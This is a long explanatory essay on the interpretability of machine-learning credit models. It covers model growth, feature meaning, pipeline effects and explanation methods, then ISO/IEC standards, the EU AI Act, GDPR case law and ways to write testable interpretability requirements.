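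With the default pruning method of C4.5, a standard program for training decision trees, accuracy levelled off early on 16 of the 19 datasets as training data was added. The trees kept growing on all 16. Training on only enough data to reach that level of accuracy made the trees 38 per cent smaller on average and lowered average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose on eight of the 16 datasets and fell on the other eight.

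Some of this growth comes from chance. Suppose two applicants have almost identical records, but one loses their job after getting the loan and defaults. A tree that fits both outcomes needs an extra question to separate them, such as whether the debt share is above 0.3127, even though the debt share had nothing to do with the job loss. Ten times as many loans will contain roughly ten times as many accidents like this. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) proves that, in the extreme case where the features have no connection with the outcome, the expected size of a tree that fits the training data perfectly is proportional to the number of records.

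Pruning is meant to remove these useless questions. In reduced error pruning, the program reserves some of the data and replaces a branch with a single answer if the branch does no better than that answer on the reserved cases. But a large branch contains many smaller ones, and some of them will do well on the reserved cases by luck. If engineers always reserve the same share of the data, the probability of removing a useless branch falls exponentially towards zero as the dataset grows.

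Trees also grow larger as more training cases carry the wrong label, and filtering out suspicious cases makes them substantially smaller, according to *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011). Some of the reduction comes from having fewer cases. For one program that removes confusing cases, Oates and Jensen attributed about 42 per cent of the reduction to the smaller dataset.

Recent results are consistent with this explanation. In *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, a type of tree ensemble, to classify computer network traffic.

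| Dataset | Training records | Size of the forest |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 59,910 | 86 MB |
| VNAT | 159,996 | 1,236 MB |
| IoT | 473,614 | 47 MB |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 1,057,691 | 5,258 MB |

The number of records does not determine a model's size by itself. The largest dataset produced the largest forest, but the VNAT forest is about 27 times the size of the IoT forest, although VNAT has only a third as many records. More than 95 per cent of the IoT traffic is harmless, so a tree can classify most of it with few splits. VNAT has 20 equally common classes, and its models trained for a long time without fitting the encrypted traffic. The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

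### Keeping the model small

The lender's ensemble is already immune to this kind of growth, because its engineers allow only six questions per path and 500 trees.

The choice of algorithm can affect a model's size as much as the amount of data does. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) measures size as the number of rules multiplied by the number of conditions per rule. Across the same ten datasets, the average was 24 for the paper's new method, 229 for CART (another standard tree program) and 1,069 for C4.5, about 45 times the new method's average.

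A team can also train a short model on part of its data. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) describes a method that learns a rule list from a small random sample, with a guarantee that the list is nearly as accurate as the best one for the whole dataset. The lender could use it to check whether an accurate short list exists before settling for 500 trees.

If the lender has already trained the trees, it can try to extract a smaller model from them. Every path in a tree is a rule, so the ensemble contains 32,000 rules with six conditions each. Earlier extraction methods need a lot of computation to handle so many rules, and engineers have mostly used them on trees no more than three questions deep. The method in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) removes rules and shortens the remaining ones at the same time.

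Shrinking a model can harm small groups without lowering its accuracy score. Zhou and colleagues replaced each forest with smaller trees for groups of similar traffic, then pruned those trees. On CIC-IDS2017, this made the model up to 4,500 times smaller, reducing it to 177 nodes, with no loss of accuracy. But its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell because the pruning had removed branches for rare attacks. If one in 100 of the lender's applicants is a seasonal worker, and pruning raises the error rate for these workers from 10 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, a loss that most engineers would ignore.

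### More features, many more pairs

A dataset can also grow by gaining columns. With *n* features, the number of pairs that might interact is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as when a high debt share matters more for people with irregular incomes. Twenty features form 190 pairs that could interact, and 400 features form 79,800, so 20 times as many features means 420 times as many pairs.

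A model does not have to use all these pairs. In a decision tree, two features can interact only if they appear on the same path. Each of the lender's trees has room for 258 such pairs, so the 500 trees have room for 129,000, which is more than exist. If the lender allowed only two questions per path, the ensemble could use at most 1,000 pairs, and no tree would combine more than two features for any applicant. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* quotes a textbook by Efron and Hastie, who consider depth a more natural measure of complexity than the number of trees. The lender could therefore add features without adding many interactions, if the shallower trees are accurate enough.

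### From 40 columns to "cluster 17"

A model's features can lose their meaning even when the model itself is limited. Suppose the lender's engineers want to use applicants' spending habits. They join 40 columns from banks, card companies and the credit bureau, such as monthly spending on groceries and the number of overdrafts. Where a value is missing, the pipeline fills in the average.

The columns have different units, so the engineers scale them. They subtract the average from each value and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. If applicants spend an average of 400 a month on groceries with a standard deviation of 200, someone who spends 260 gets a scaled value of −0.7.

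A clustering algorithm then sorts applicants into 50 groups. Each group *k* has a centre, which is a list of 40 typical values *cₖⱼ*. The pipeline puts an applicant with scaled values *zⱼ* into the group with the smallest distance

*dₖ* = Σ (*zⱼ* − *cₖⱼ*)²,

where the sum runs over the 40 columns. The credit model receives only the number of the group, and the explanation tool reports that "cluster 17" added 12 points to the applicant's risk.

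That may be an accurate account of the model, but it doesn't show the applicant which habits put them in the group, so they can't know whether the data are wrong or what they could change. The number 17 is also arbitrary, so the same group might be number 31 after the next run.

The attribution can also hide an error. Suppose the applicant's distance is 30 from the centre of group 17 and 31 from that of group 22. Their income from a second job was missing, so the pipeline filled in the average, which is 0 after scaling. The centre of group 17 has 0 in that column and the centre of group 22 has 1.5. If the applicant's true value is 1.5, the distance to group 17 rises by 2.25, to 32.25, and the distance to group 22 falls by the same amount, to 28.75. The applicant then belongs in group 22, and 12 points of risk came from replacing the missing income with the average.

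*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that models are only as interpretable as their features. The team had worked with social workers who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. A linear model with more than 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. In user studies, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not the type of model or explanation. People had chosen these features by hand and described them in ordinary language, but some of the wording was awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other features were clear but puzzling. One expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for two parents would lower the risk.

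Zytek and colleagues therefore split "interpretable feature" into more specific properties. The table applies some of them to the lender's feature.

| Property | Meaning | Does "cluster 17" have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Probably |
| Readable | It uses words or codes the reader knows | No |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that the reader can reason about | No |
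| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it relates to the outcome | Only with a description of the group |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Only if the pipeline keeps the link |
| Simulatable | The reader can recompute it from the raw data | Only with the scaling figures and all 50 centres |

One remedy is to transform features back into their original form before showing them to people. The lender could undo the scaling, mark every filled-in value and show the columns that brought the applicant closest to group 17. Zytek and colleagues found that security analysts preferred the relevant raw logs to features computed from them. Doctors also found some summaries of a patient's measurements less interpretable than the original signals.

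Processing can also make data more meaningful. In the child-welfare project, users relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. People already think in terms of these groups, whereas the lender's group 17 exists only in its pipeline. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up different kinds of abuse referral to reduce the data on screen.

These lessons come mostly from the team's own projects in five fields, and few other researchers have measured the problem. Of 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues found on interpretable features, only 30 gave any definition or measure, and only one directly measured interpretability in a user study. In that study, 35 people received a feature's formula and tried to calculate its value on new data. The lender could give its officers the same test, and would probably find that they can calculate a debt share but not a cluster number.

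### Changing one input changes the rest

Even a clearly defined feature can change its role in the model when something else in the pipeline changes. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this the principle that changing anything changes everything in their 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Machine learning mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter the weights of all the others. The principle also covers training settings and the selection of data.

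For example, suppose the lender estimates applicants' true incomes from two imperfect sources, the figure on the application form and the salary payments in the bank account. A linear model multiplies each source's difference from the average by a weight. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, the best weight for source *i* is

*wᵢ* = (1/*vᵢ*) / (1 + 1/*v₁* + 1/*v₂*),

where *vᵢ* is the variance of that source's errors divided by the variance of true incomes. If both values are 0.5, each source has a weight of 0.40. Then one bank changes its data feed and some salary payments go missing, which raises *v₂* to 2. After retraining, the form has a weight of 0.57 and the salary payments have a weight of 0.14.

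The form now counts for more in every decision, although the form itself has not changed. An applicant who understated their income on it will get a worse result than they would have last month. An explanation tool can correctly name the form as the main reason for the result, but an engineer who wants to know why the result changed has to find out about the bank's feed.

Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades, in which one model learns to correct the output of another. Suppose the lender's general model overstates the risk of applicants under 25 by five points, and a newer model for car loans learns to subtract those five points. If engineers fix the general model, the car-loan model will understate the risk until they retrain it too. Anyone who reads the car-loan model will see five points subtracted for applicants under 25, but won't be able to make sense of this without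 knowing the general model's history.

Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine-learning code may make up at most 5 per cent of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out. Data preparation can turn into what they call a pipeline jungle of joins, sampling steps and intermediate files, which takes a lot of work to test. Their paper draws on experience and does not measure how common these problems are.

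They recommend keeping a fixed version of an unstable input until engineers have checked its replacement. This would have protected the lender from a silent change to the bureau's credit score, but the old version becomes outdated and someone has to maintain both. They also recommend regularly leaving out one feature at a time to find those that contribute almost nothing. Removing these leaves the lender with fewer features that can change unexpectedly.

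### Finding the faulty step

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Several suggested that once a model is in use, interpretability problems may come from the surrounding software instead of the model. One lead data scientist described a fault that arose because a colleague had told the team to reuse old parameters. The hard part was working out "which side has the problem" and getting the right people to fix it.

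Six people interviewed by Hong and colleagues said that investigating unexpected behaviour can lead them to inspect parts of the system beyond a single model. A data engineer at a bank said that rerunning two years of data can take several days to produce results. More data can therefore slow down an explanation even if the model stays the same size. The interviews don't show how often the pipeline causes unexpected behaviour, because Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals and chose people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate models' results.

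An engineer can often locate a fault by correcting one intermediate result at a time. If correcting the output of step 3 makes a wrong decision right, the fault lies in step 3 or earlier. If correcting the output of step 2 instead makes no difference, the fault is probably in step 3. This method works well when every step always gives the same output for the same input.

The test is less reliable when the steps are language-model agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do next. The lender might have one agent read letters, another check employers and a third recommend a decision. If the recommendation changes in one out of ten runs with identical inputs, a single change after a correction is weak evidence that the correction caused it. The engineer would have to run the original and corrected versions many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal. A corrected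 result may also cause later agents to take different steps, so the two runs may no longer match step by step.

### Passing an explanation back through several models

Some features are the output of another organisation's model. If a refusal letter lists "your credit score" as the reason, the applicant still doesn't know what lowered the score, and the credit bureau may not want to reveal its model.

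Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proposed a way for the lender and the bureau to explain the decision together. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant and uses a method such as SHAP to give the credit score a share of the difference in risk. The bureau then divides that share among its own features:

share of feature *j* = share of the score × (effect of *j* on the score / total difference in the score).

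Suppose the applicant's credit score is 560, the reference applicant's is 700, and the lender attributes 20 points of risk to the difference. The bureau finds that missed payments account for 105 points of the 140-point difference and a short credit history for the other 35. Missed payments then receive 20 × 105/140 = 15 points of risk, and the short history receives 5. The method repeats this for many reference applicants and averages the results.

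Chen and colleagues tested the method on a credit dataset with a bank model that used the scores from a fraud model and a credit model. Explaining the bank model alone showed that these two scores were very important. Passing the shares back showed, for example, that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. The method identified influential features about as well as the best general-purpose tools and was several orders of magnitude faster. It also lets each company keep its model private, whereas those tools need access to all three models.

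The companies do have to agree on the same reference applicants, because the reference group can change how important a feature appears. In a model that predicts deaths, Chen and colleagues found that sex was an important feature for a 74-year-old man when he was compared with the general population, but had no importance when he was compared with other older men. If the bureau and the lender used different reference groups, their shares would be based on different comparisons and could not be combined.

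The formula can also go badly wrong when a model has sharp cut-offs. Suppose the bureau subtracts 60 points for missed payments and adds 59 for a long history, so the applicant scores 699 against the reference applicant's 700. The lender's trees add 20 points of risk for any score below 700. The formula then gives missed payments 20 × (−60)/(−1) = 1,200 points of risk and the long history −1,180. The two shares add up to 20, as they should, but neither is a possible change in a risk that runs from 0 to 100. Applying the Shapley formula directly to the combined model would give missed payments 20 points and the history none. Averaging over many reference applicants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

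Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee all the properties that make Shapley values attractive. They consider it better suited to finding faults than to high-stakes decisions, where they suggest using exact methods or interpretable models if possible. The method covers chains of linear models, trees and neural networks, so it doesn't apply directly to the clustering step that produced group 17. But the lender owns that part of the pipeline, so it can treat clustering and scoring as one black box whose inputs are the 40 raw columns. The lender can then explain a score in terms of overdrafts instead of a cluster number, although the explanation still depends on the choice of substitute values.

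### Volume, speed and variety

*Quality Assurance Technologies of Big Data Applications* describes an approach to specifying quality requirements for big data systems. Engineers cross each property of big data with each quality attribute and ask what the system needs where the two meet. The review considers the approach to be at an early stage and notes that nobody had applied it in the development of big data applications. The review's own table of properties and attributes includes reliability, performance and scalability, but not interpretability. The lender's engineers could add it like this:

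| Property of the data | Effect on interpretability | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Unrestricted models grow, and rerunning past data takes longer | The size limit applies after every retraining |
| Speed | Inputs and models change between a decision and its explanation | Staff can reproduce a decision with the data and model of that day |
| Variety | More sources lead to more joins, filled-in values and possible interactions | Every feature has a definition that officers can apply to raw data |

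Speed also makes explanation harder, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the system larger. If the lender retrains its model every night and an applicant appeals after three weeks, the officer sees a model that has changed 21 times. The debt share will have changed too, because the pipeline has received new transactions. An explanation from the current system may therefore be wrong for the decision under appeal, even if it would be correct for one made today. Keeping a record of each version, known as a provenance record, would prevent this mismatch.

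The review also suggests that properties of big data affect data quality first and software quality afterwards. The missing income in the cluster example follows this pattern. Joining more sources created a gap, the pipeline filled it with an average, and the explanation then presented that average as a fact about the applicant.

### Architectural choices have side effects

Splitting a large system into parts may make it easier to understand, but design choices like this can involve trade-offs. In *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025) reviewed 206 sources on such choices. They identified 16 tactics for improving 11 quality attributes and 85 potential trade-offs, an average of more than five per tactic.

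Their two tactics for explainability, LIME and rule-based models, concern the model more than the pipeline. They list splitting a system into components as a way to make it easier to maintain and to move elsewhere. But they cite a warning that reusing components can introduce new risks, because engineers have no established way to decide what they need to know about a component built for another system. Monitoring all the data in real time can improve fairness, reliability and accuracy, but uses more computing resources when there is a lot of data.

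In their network experiments, Zhou and colleagues split the task by grouping similar kinds of traffic, training one tree for each group and using a separate model to send each case to the right tree. On UNSW-NB15, this reduced the size of the model from 86 to 2.5 MB and raised the F1 score from 0.69 to 0.71. With random groups, the score was only 0.67. The trees are easier to read than a forest, but to explain a result, an analyst must now also explain why the case went to that tree. The lender would avoid this problem if it trained separate models for mortgages and car loans, because the application form already determines which model to use.

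### Growth that need not hurt

More records can make a system easier to check without making it harder to explain. If one in 1,000 applicants is a seasonal worker, one million past loans include about 1,000 to seasonal workers, and ten million include about 10,000. If roughly a tenth of these workers default, the larger set of loans cuts the margin of error on their default rate from about 1.9 to 0.6 percentage points. The lender can then see whether its model is accurate for seasonal workers, and the model can still have 500 trees with six questions per path.

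New sources can make some explanations simpler. The lender might have created its 50 spending groups because it had only patchy data from several companies. If it later receives complete bank records, it can replace "cluster 17" with the number of overdrafts in the past year. The pipeline will process far more data, but a refused applicant can check that number against their own bank statements.

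## What do standards and laws ask for?

A lender in the European Union cannot decide alone how well people should understand its system, because standards bodies, lawmakers and courts have written rules or guidance on the subject. None has set a measure of understanding. They could ask for a property of the model, such as a size limit, which the lender's 500 trees would exceed. They could ask for a document, which the lender could write in a week. Or they could ask for an effect on a reader, such as an applicant knowing what to dispute, which nobody can confirm without considering the reader.

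### Transparency in the ISO/IEC quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 is the international quality model for AI systems, a structured list of attributes that engineers can use to check their requirements for gaps. It extends an older series of standards for ordinary software. The first edition came out in June 2023, and the European version, ISO/IEC (2024), adopts it unchanged.

The closest attribute to interpretability in this model is transparency, the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. The draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2022), lists transparency under usability, as a quality of the product, and under satisfaction, as a quality of the product in use. Explainability is not a separate attribute. The draft mentions that transparency can assist it, and lists it with items such as privacy and labour practices in a note on reducing societal and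 ethical risks.

The draft gives no measure of transparency. For correctness, it refers engineers to a specification with measures for classification models, and for robustness, to a document on assessment methods. For transparency, it refers them only to a discussion of the topic. It describes what transparent systems have, such as logs, documented components and data that engineers can track at each step. Even if the lender provided all of this and printed its 500 trees, the credit officers would be unable to follow a decision. The draft also says that the information should suit people's objectives and know-how, but gives no way to check whether it does. A companion specification on evaluating AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), lists transparency as a usability topic.

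*prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, from the European standards body CEN, contains the draft second edition of the standard. Voting on it closed on 12 March 2026. ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in June, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft has 46 product attributes under nine headings, and neither interpretability nor explainability is one of the attributes. Transparency is now under "interaction capability". A new attribute for AI services, traceability, means tracing a service's outcomes to its users' needs, not tracing a refusal to the data behind it. The foreword's list of main changes includes environmental sustainability but no measure of transparency.

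### What the explainability specification adds

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers what the quality model leaves out. It is meant to help people comply with regulations, whichever of the competing terms those regulations use. It considers what people in ten roles, from developer to auditor to the person a decision affects, might want from an explanation. Developers need to know how the system works because they can change it, while a loan applicant is better served by an explanation of things they can understand and control.

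The specification also covers the whole life of a system, including how to evaluate the explanation component during testing. It defines behavioural accuracy, a term close to fidelity, as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. But the definition has no threshold, and the list of approaches is explicitly non-exhaustive. The lender could use the specification to choose a method and identify readers it had overlooked, but not to find out whether its explanations are good enough.

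It advises that explanations for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This advice needs care. Some simplification is unavoidable with 500 trees, but a lender could take it as permission to give applicants a simple explanation that the trees don't support. The ISO/IEC draft includes an annex on limitations, with entries on over-interpretation and excessively persuasive explanations.

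### Article 13: what the maker owes the user

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. If the lender buys its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds its own system, it is both.

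Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement is defined by its effect on deployers. The article also requires instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

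A provider whose system has no such ability might argue that this item doesn't apply. The provider would still have to enable deployers to interpret the output, but the article doesn't specify how well they must interpret it or how much training they should have first. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for several parts of the article. These techniques are a reasonable start, but a SHAP chart doesn't help officers interpret the output if they misread it.

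How well officers can interpret a score also depends on what they know. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they only have to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Article 13 gives the refused applicant nothing directly, because every duty in it runs from provider to deployer.

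### Article 86: what the user owes the applicant

Article 86 sets out the applicant's right. According to the European Commission text, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

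The lender could describe the system's role in a sentence: "Our model estimated your risk of default, and an officer refused the loan because the estimate was above our limit." The main elements are harder to identify. They could be the features with the largest SHAP values, the features in a smallest sufficient reason, or the officer's own grounds. The article doesn't specify which, and it sets no deadline for the reply. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That would give the explanation a purpose, but it is BEUC's interpretation and isn't stated in the article.

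Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a piece published by AlgoSoc, its practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 86 probably matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions.

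### When the two articles apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties for those systems, including those in Article 13. For credit scoring, which the law firm COBALT names among the affected systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

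The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still seems to apply to that article. On a literal reading, an applicant refused today could already demand an explanation. However, the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that decide this do not apply until December 2027. If the right already applies, a deployer that bought its system must provide explanations more than a year before the provider must supply the information needed to write them.

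A transitional rule is a stronger reason to doubt that the right has any effect yet. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Because the date is still in the future, this rule covers every credit model now in use, and none can yet have undergone such a change. Applicants therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, but no court has settled the question.

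The same rule could exempt the lender's current system for years afterwards. Retraining the 500 trees on new loans probably wouldn't change their design, but replacing them with a neural network probably would. The effect of adding 40 columns and a clustering step is much less clear. A lender that wants to avoid Article 13 therefore has a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one would be easier to explain.

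### Why a formula is not an explanation

The GDPR already applies, whether or not these dates change. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

An Austrian court and the city of Vienna disagreed about whether the same information about an automated credit assessment was meaningful. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided enough information. Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined because it considered that the company had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing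 more since the ruling.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not concise and intelligible enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court said the right to an explanation exists so that people can understand a decision well enough to give their view of it and contest it. It suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

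In the LIME example, the applicant's predicted risk would fall below the lender's limit if their debt share dropped from 41 to 35 per cent. The lender could send this applicant several different letters.

| Letter to the applicant | Would it satisfy the judgment? |
|---|---|
| A file containing all 500 trees | No, because it is an algorithm without an explanation |
| The 3,000 questions and answers behind the score | No, because it describes every step |
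| "We assessed your finances using statistical methods" | Almost certainly not, because it doesn't explain how the lender used this person's data |
| "Your debt share added 15 points to your risk" | Uncertain, because it names a factor but not what would have changed the result |
| "You spend 41% of your income on debt. At 35%, with everything else the same, we would have approved the loan" | Probably, if it also explains what data the lender used and how |

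To write the last letter, the lender has to run the model again with different inputs, but it doesn't have to simplify the model. It must use the version that made the decision, because the court asked for the procedure actually applied. The court's wording is also a problem for explanations that put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. If a letter is based on a surrogate model whose prediction for this applicant differs from that of the trees, it could be clear and still describe a procedure the lender never used.

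The lender might object that publishing the 35 per cent threshold would help applicants manipulate their figures, or that its model is a trade secret. Under the court's ruling, companies cannot settle such objections themselves. A company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A national law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

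The judgment covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding an officer who approves whatever the model recommends does not necessarily exempt a lender. The court had held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The credit bureau may therefore also owe the applicant an explanation.

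### What bank supervisors want to know

Supervisors, by contrast, are concerned with whether a bank understands its models well enough to control the risk of using them. *Managing Explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It finds that supervisors' guidelines on model risk seldom mention explainability explicitly, but that many of their provisions, such as those on documentation and validation, are hard to meet without it.

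The paper suggests that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks properly and have adequate safeguards. It is more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. For these, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of exposure, or set a floor below which a model cannot lower the capital requirement. A floor is the kind of alternative Krishnan recommends looking for, because it limits the damage from a model that nobody fully understands without making the model easier to understand. These are the four writers' views and do not bind supervisors.

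### A property, a document or an effect?

| Text | Who should understand | What it asks for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Relevant stakeholders | Mostly documents and records | None |
| TS 6254 | A given audience | An effect, with a list of methods | None |
| Article 13 | The deployer | An effect, and a document with listed contents | None |
| Article 86 | The affected person | An explanation that is clear and meaningful | None |
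| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | The person assessed | An intelligible account of the procedure applied | None, but it rules out a bare formula |
| *Managing Explanations* | The bank and its supervisor | Control of the risk | Left to supervisors |

None of these texts limits a model's size or requires a particular type of model, so the lender can keep its 500 trees under all of them. Article 13 comes closest to regulating the model because it covers how providers design their systems, but whether a design complies depends on what deployers can do with the output.

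There are good reasons to leave the wording open. The AI Act covers exam marking, border control and loans, and no single number would suit all of them. A precise rule can also require the wrong thing. If the law had required SHAP values, the lender could have chosen whichever comparison group produced the most convenient shares. A requirement for short formulas would have favoured the two-feature model that made people worse at noticing an absurd apartment price. Open wording also lets courts respond to methods that lawmakers had not heard of.

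General legal terms cause delay and uncertainty. The GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" meant. CK spent much of that time in a dispute that most people would have abandoned, over a contract worth 120 euros a year. The AI Act relies on technical standards to fill in its general terms, and the European Union gave the late arrival of those standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. In the meantime, companies trying to comply properly cannot tell when they have done enough, while others can choose the least demanding reading of "meaningful".

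The judgment suggests a way to reduce this drawback. It lets companies choose how to explain a decision, but requires that the explanation enable the reader to contest it. Article 86 could have stated the same purpose in a single clause. Lawmakers still could not have set a numerical target for this that suited every system in the Union, but the lender has only one system to specify and knows who will read its letters.

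## Can an interpretability requirement be written so that it can be tested?

The lender can write a testable interpretability requirement by naming a reader, a task and a pass mark. It will need several of these requirements, because an officer who can predict the system's decisions may still misread its terms, and neither predicting decisions nor understanding terms helps a refused applicant. Practitioners report that they lack established measures of interpretability, so the lender will have to design its own tests.

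### What practitioners report

In the winter of 2020–21, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed ten engineers and researchers who worked with machine learning in fields such as medicine, vehicles and computer security. All ten said they measured quality requirements for their systems or needed to. They could name standard measures for accuracy but found explainability and fairness hard to measure. The chief data scientist of a healthcare company said the company was "way behind" on quality requirements compared with functional ones.

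The ten also disagreed about what to measure. Six of them measured qualities of the model, four measured qualities of the whole system, and three measured qualities of the data (some gave more than one answer). The choice matters for interpretability because a readable model can depend on features that nobody understands.

Habibullah and colleagues followed up with an online survey and analysed up to 30 responses, half of them from Sweden and almost half from researchers. Nineteen of the 25 people who answered the question agreed that missing baselines make quality requirements for machine learning hard to measure. A baseline is a known result to compare with. Engineers know that a response time of five seconds is slow, but they have no baseline for judging whether it is good that officers predicted 14 of 20 decisions. Twenty-five of 27 respondents agreed that measurement depends on context.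 A software architect commented that "most important in industry are acceptance criteria", because engineers derive their test scenarios from them.

Most of this evidence is about quality requirements in general. In *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that combines the team's studies, Habibullah (2025) reports that eight of the ten interviewees mentioned accuracy or correctness, four mentioned explainability and only one mentioned interpretability. Survey respondents rated interpretability as fairly important, with averages of 3.78 in industry and 3.25 in academia on a scale from 1 to 5, though each group had only about ten members.

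The team also proposes a template for writing such requirements, with fields for the measurement and its target, in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024). Their worked example is a lane-detection model that must reach an F-score of 99.99999 per cent. They define interpretability, but their sample measures cover only accuracy and reliability. The thesis adds new measures for maintainability.

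Five practitioners reviewed the framework. Three said that some attributes may be too hard to measure or not critical enough to be worth measuring, and three said that filling in the template for every requirement would take too long. Three also wanted it to cover stakeholders' roles more explicitly. The template has fields for who suggested a requirement and who is responsible for it, but none for who has to understand the system, so an engineer using it for interpretability would have to add one.

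### Allowing only certain types of model

One way to avoid measuring people is to decide in advance which models count as interpretable. *Modeling Quality and Machine Learning Pipelines through Extended Feature Models* (d'Aloisio, Di Marco and Stilo, 2022) takes this approach in a planned tool for designing pipelines. An expert draws a diagram of all the components a pipeline could have and the rules for combining them. A designer then states the requirements, and the tool discards every component that conflicts with them.

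D'Aloisio and colleagues give the example of a pipeline that sorts cases into several classes using one of four types of classifier: nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a neural network or a decision tree. A designer can require a fairness measure of at most 0.2, but the tool has to build and run each pipeline to check it. Interpretability can be checked without running the pipeline. They argue that it "can hold only for white-box approaches", such as decision trees, so the expert can label each component beforehand. If the lender required interpretability, it could rule out the neural network before anyone trained it.

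The check takes seconds, and its result stays valid after retraining because retraining doesn't change the type of model. But the check verifies only the type. A single decision tree with 31,500 questions would pass, although it has as many questions as the lender's 500 trees combined. A tree with one question about "cluster 17" would also pass. The label is also the same whether the reader is a data engineer or a refused applicant.

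Other components can also make a readable model less interpretable. d'Aloisio and colleagues note that methods for improving fairness can do this because they change some values in the data. If the lender's pipeline adjusted incomes to remove differences between groups, an officer could follow every branch of the tree, but the incomes in it would not be ones that applicants actually had. d'Aloisio and colleagues leave explanations for black boxes to future work, so the lender's main difficulty remains.

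### Requiring records

Vonderhaar and colleagues break the requirement down into records that the pipeline must keep, since a tester can easily check whether a record exists. Their first case is a linear regression with one input variable, taken from a public tutorial. They write seven requirements for it, which come to this:

1. The development pipeline includes interpretations of predictions for the user.
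2. Everything produced during development is traceable, to ensure interpretability.
3. The pipeline saves provenance, to make this tracing possible.
4. It saves the training data.
5. It saves the test data.
6. It saves the steps that prepared the data.
7. It saves the regression function.

The last four are functional requirements that a tester can check one by one. Vonderhaar and colleagues reason that if the pipeline has saved these four items, it has saved provenance, so its products are traceable and the model is interpretable.

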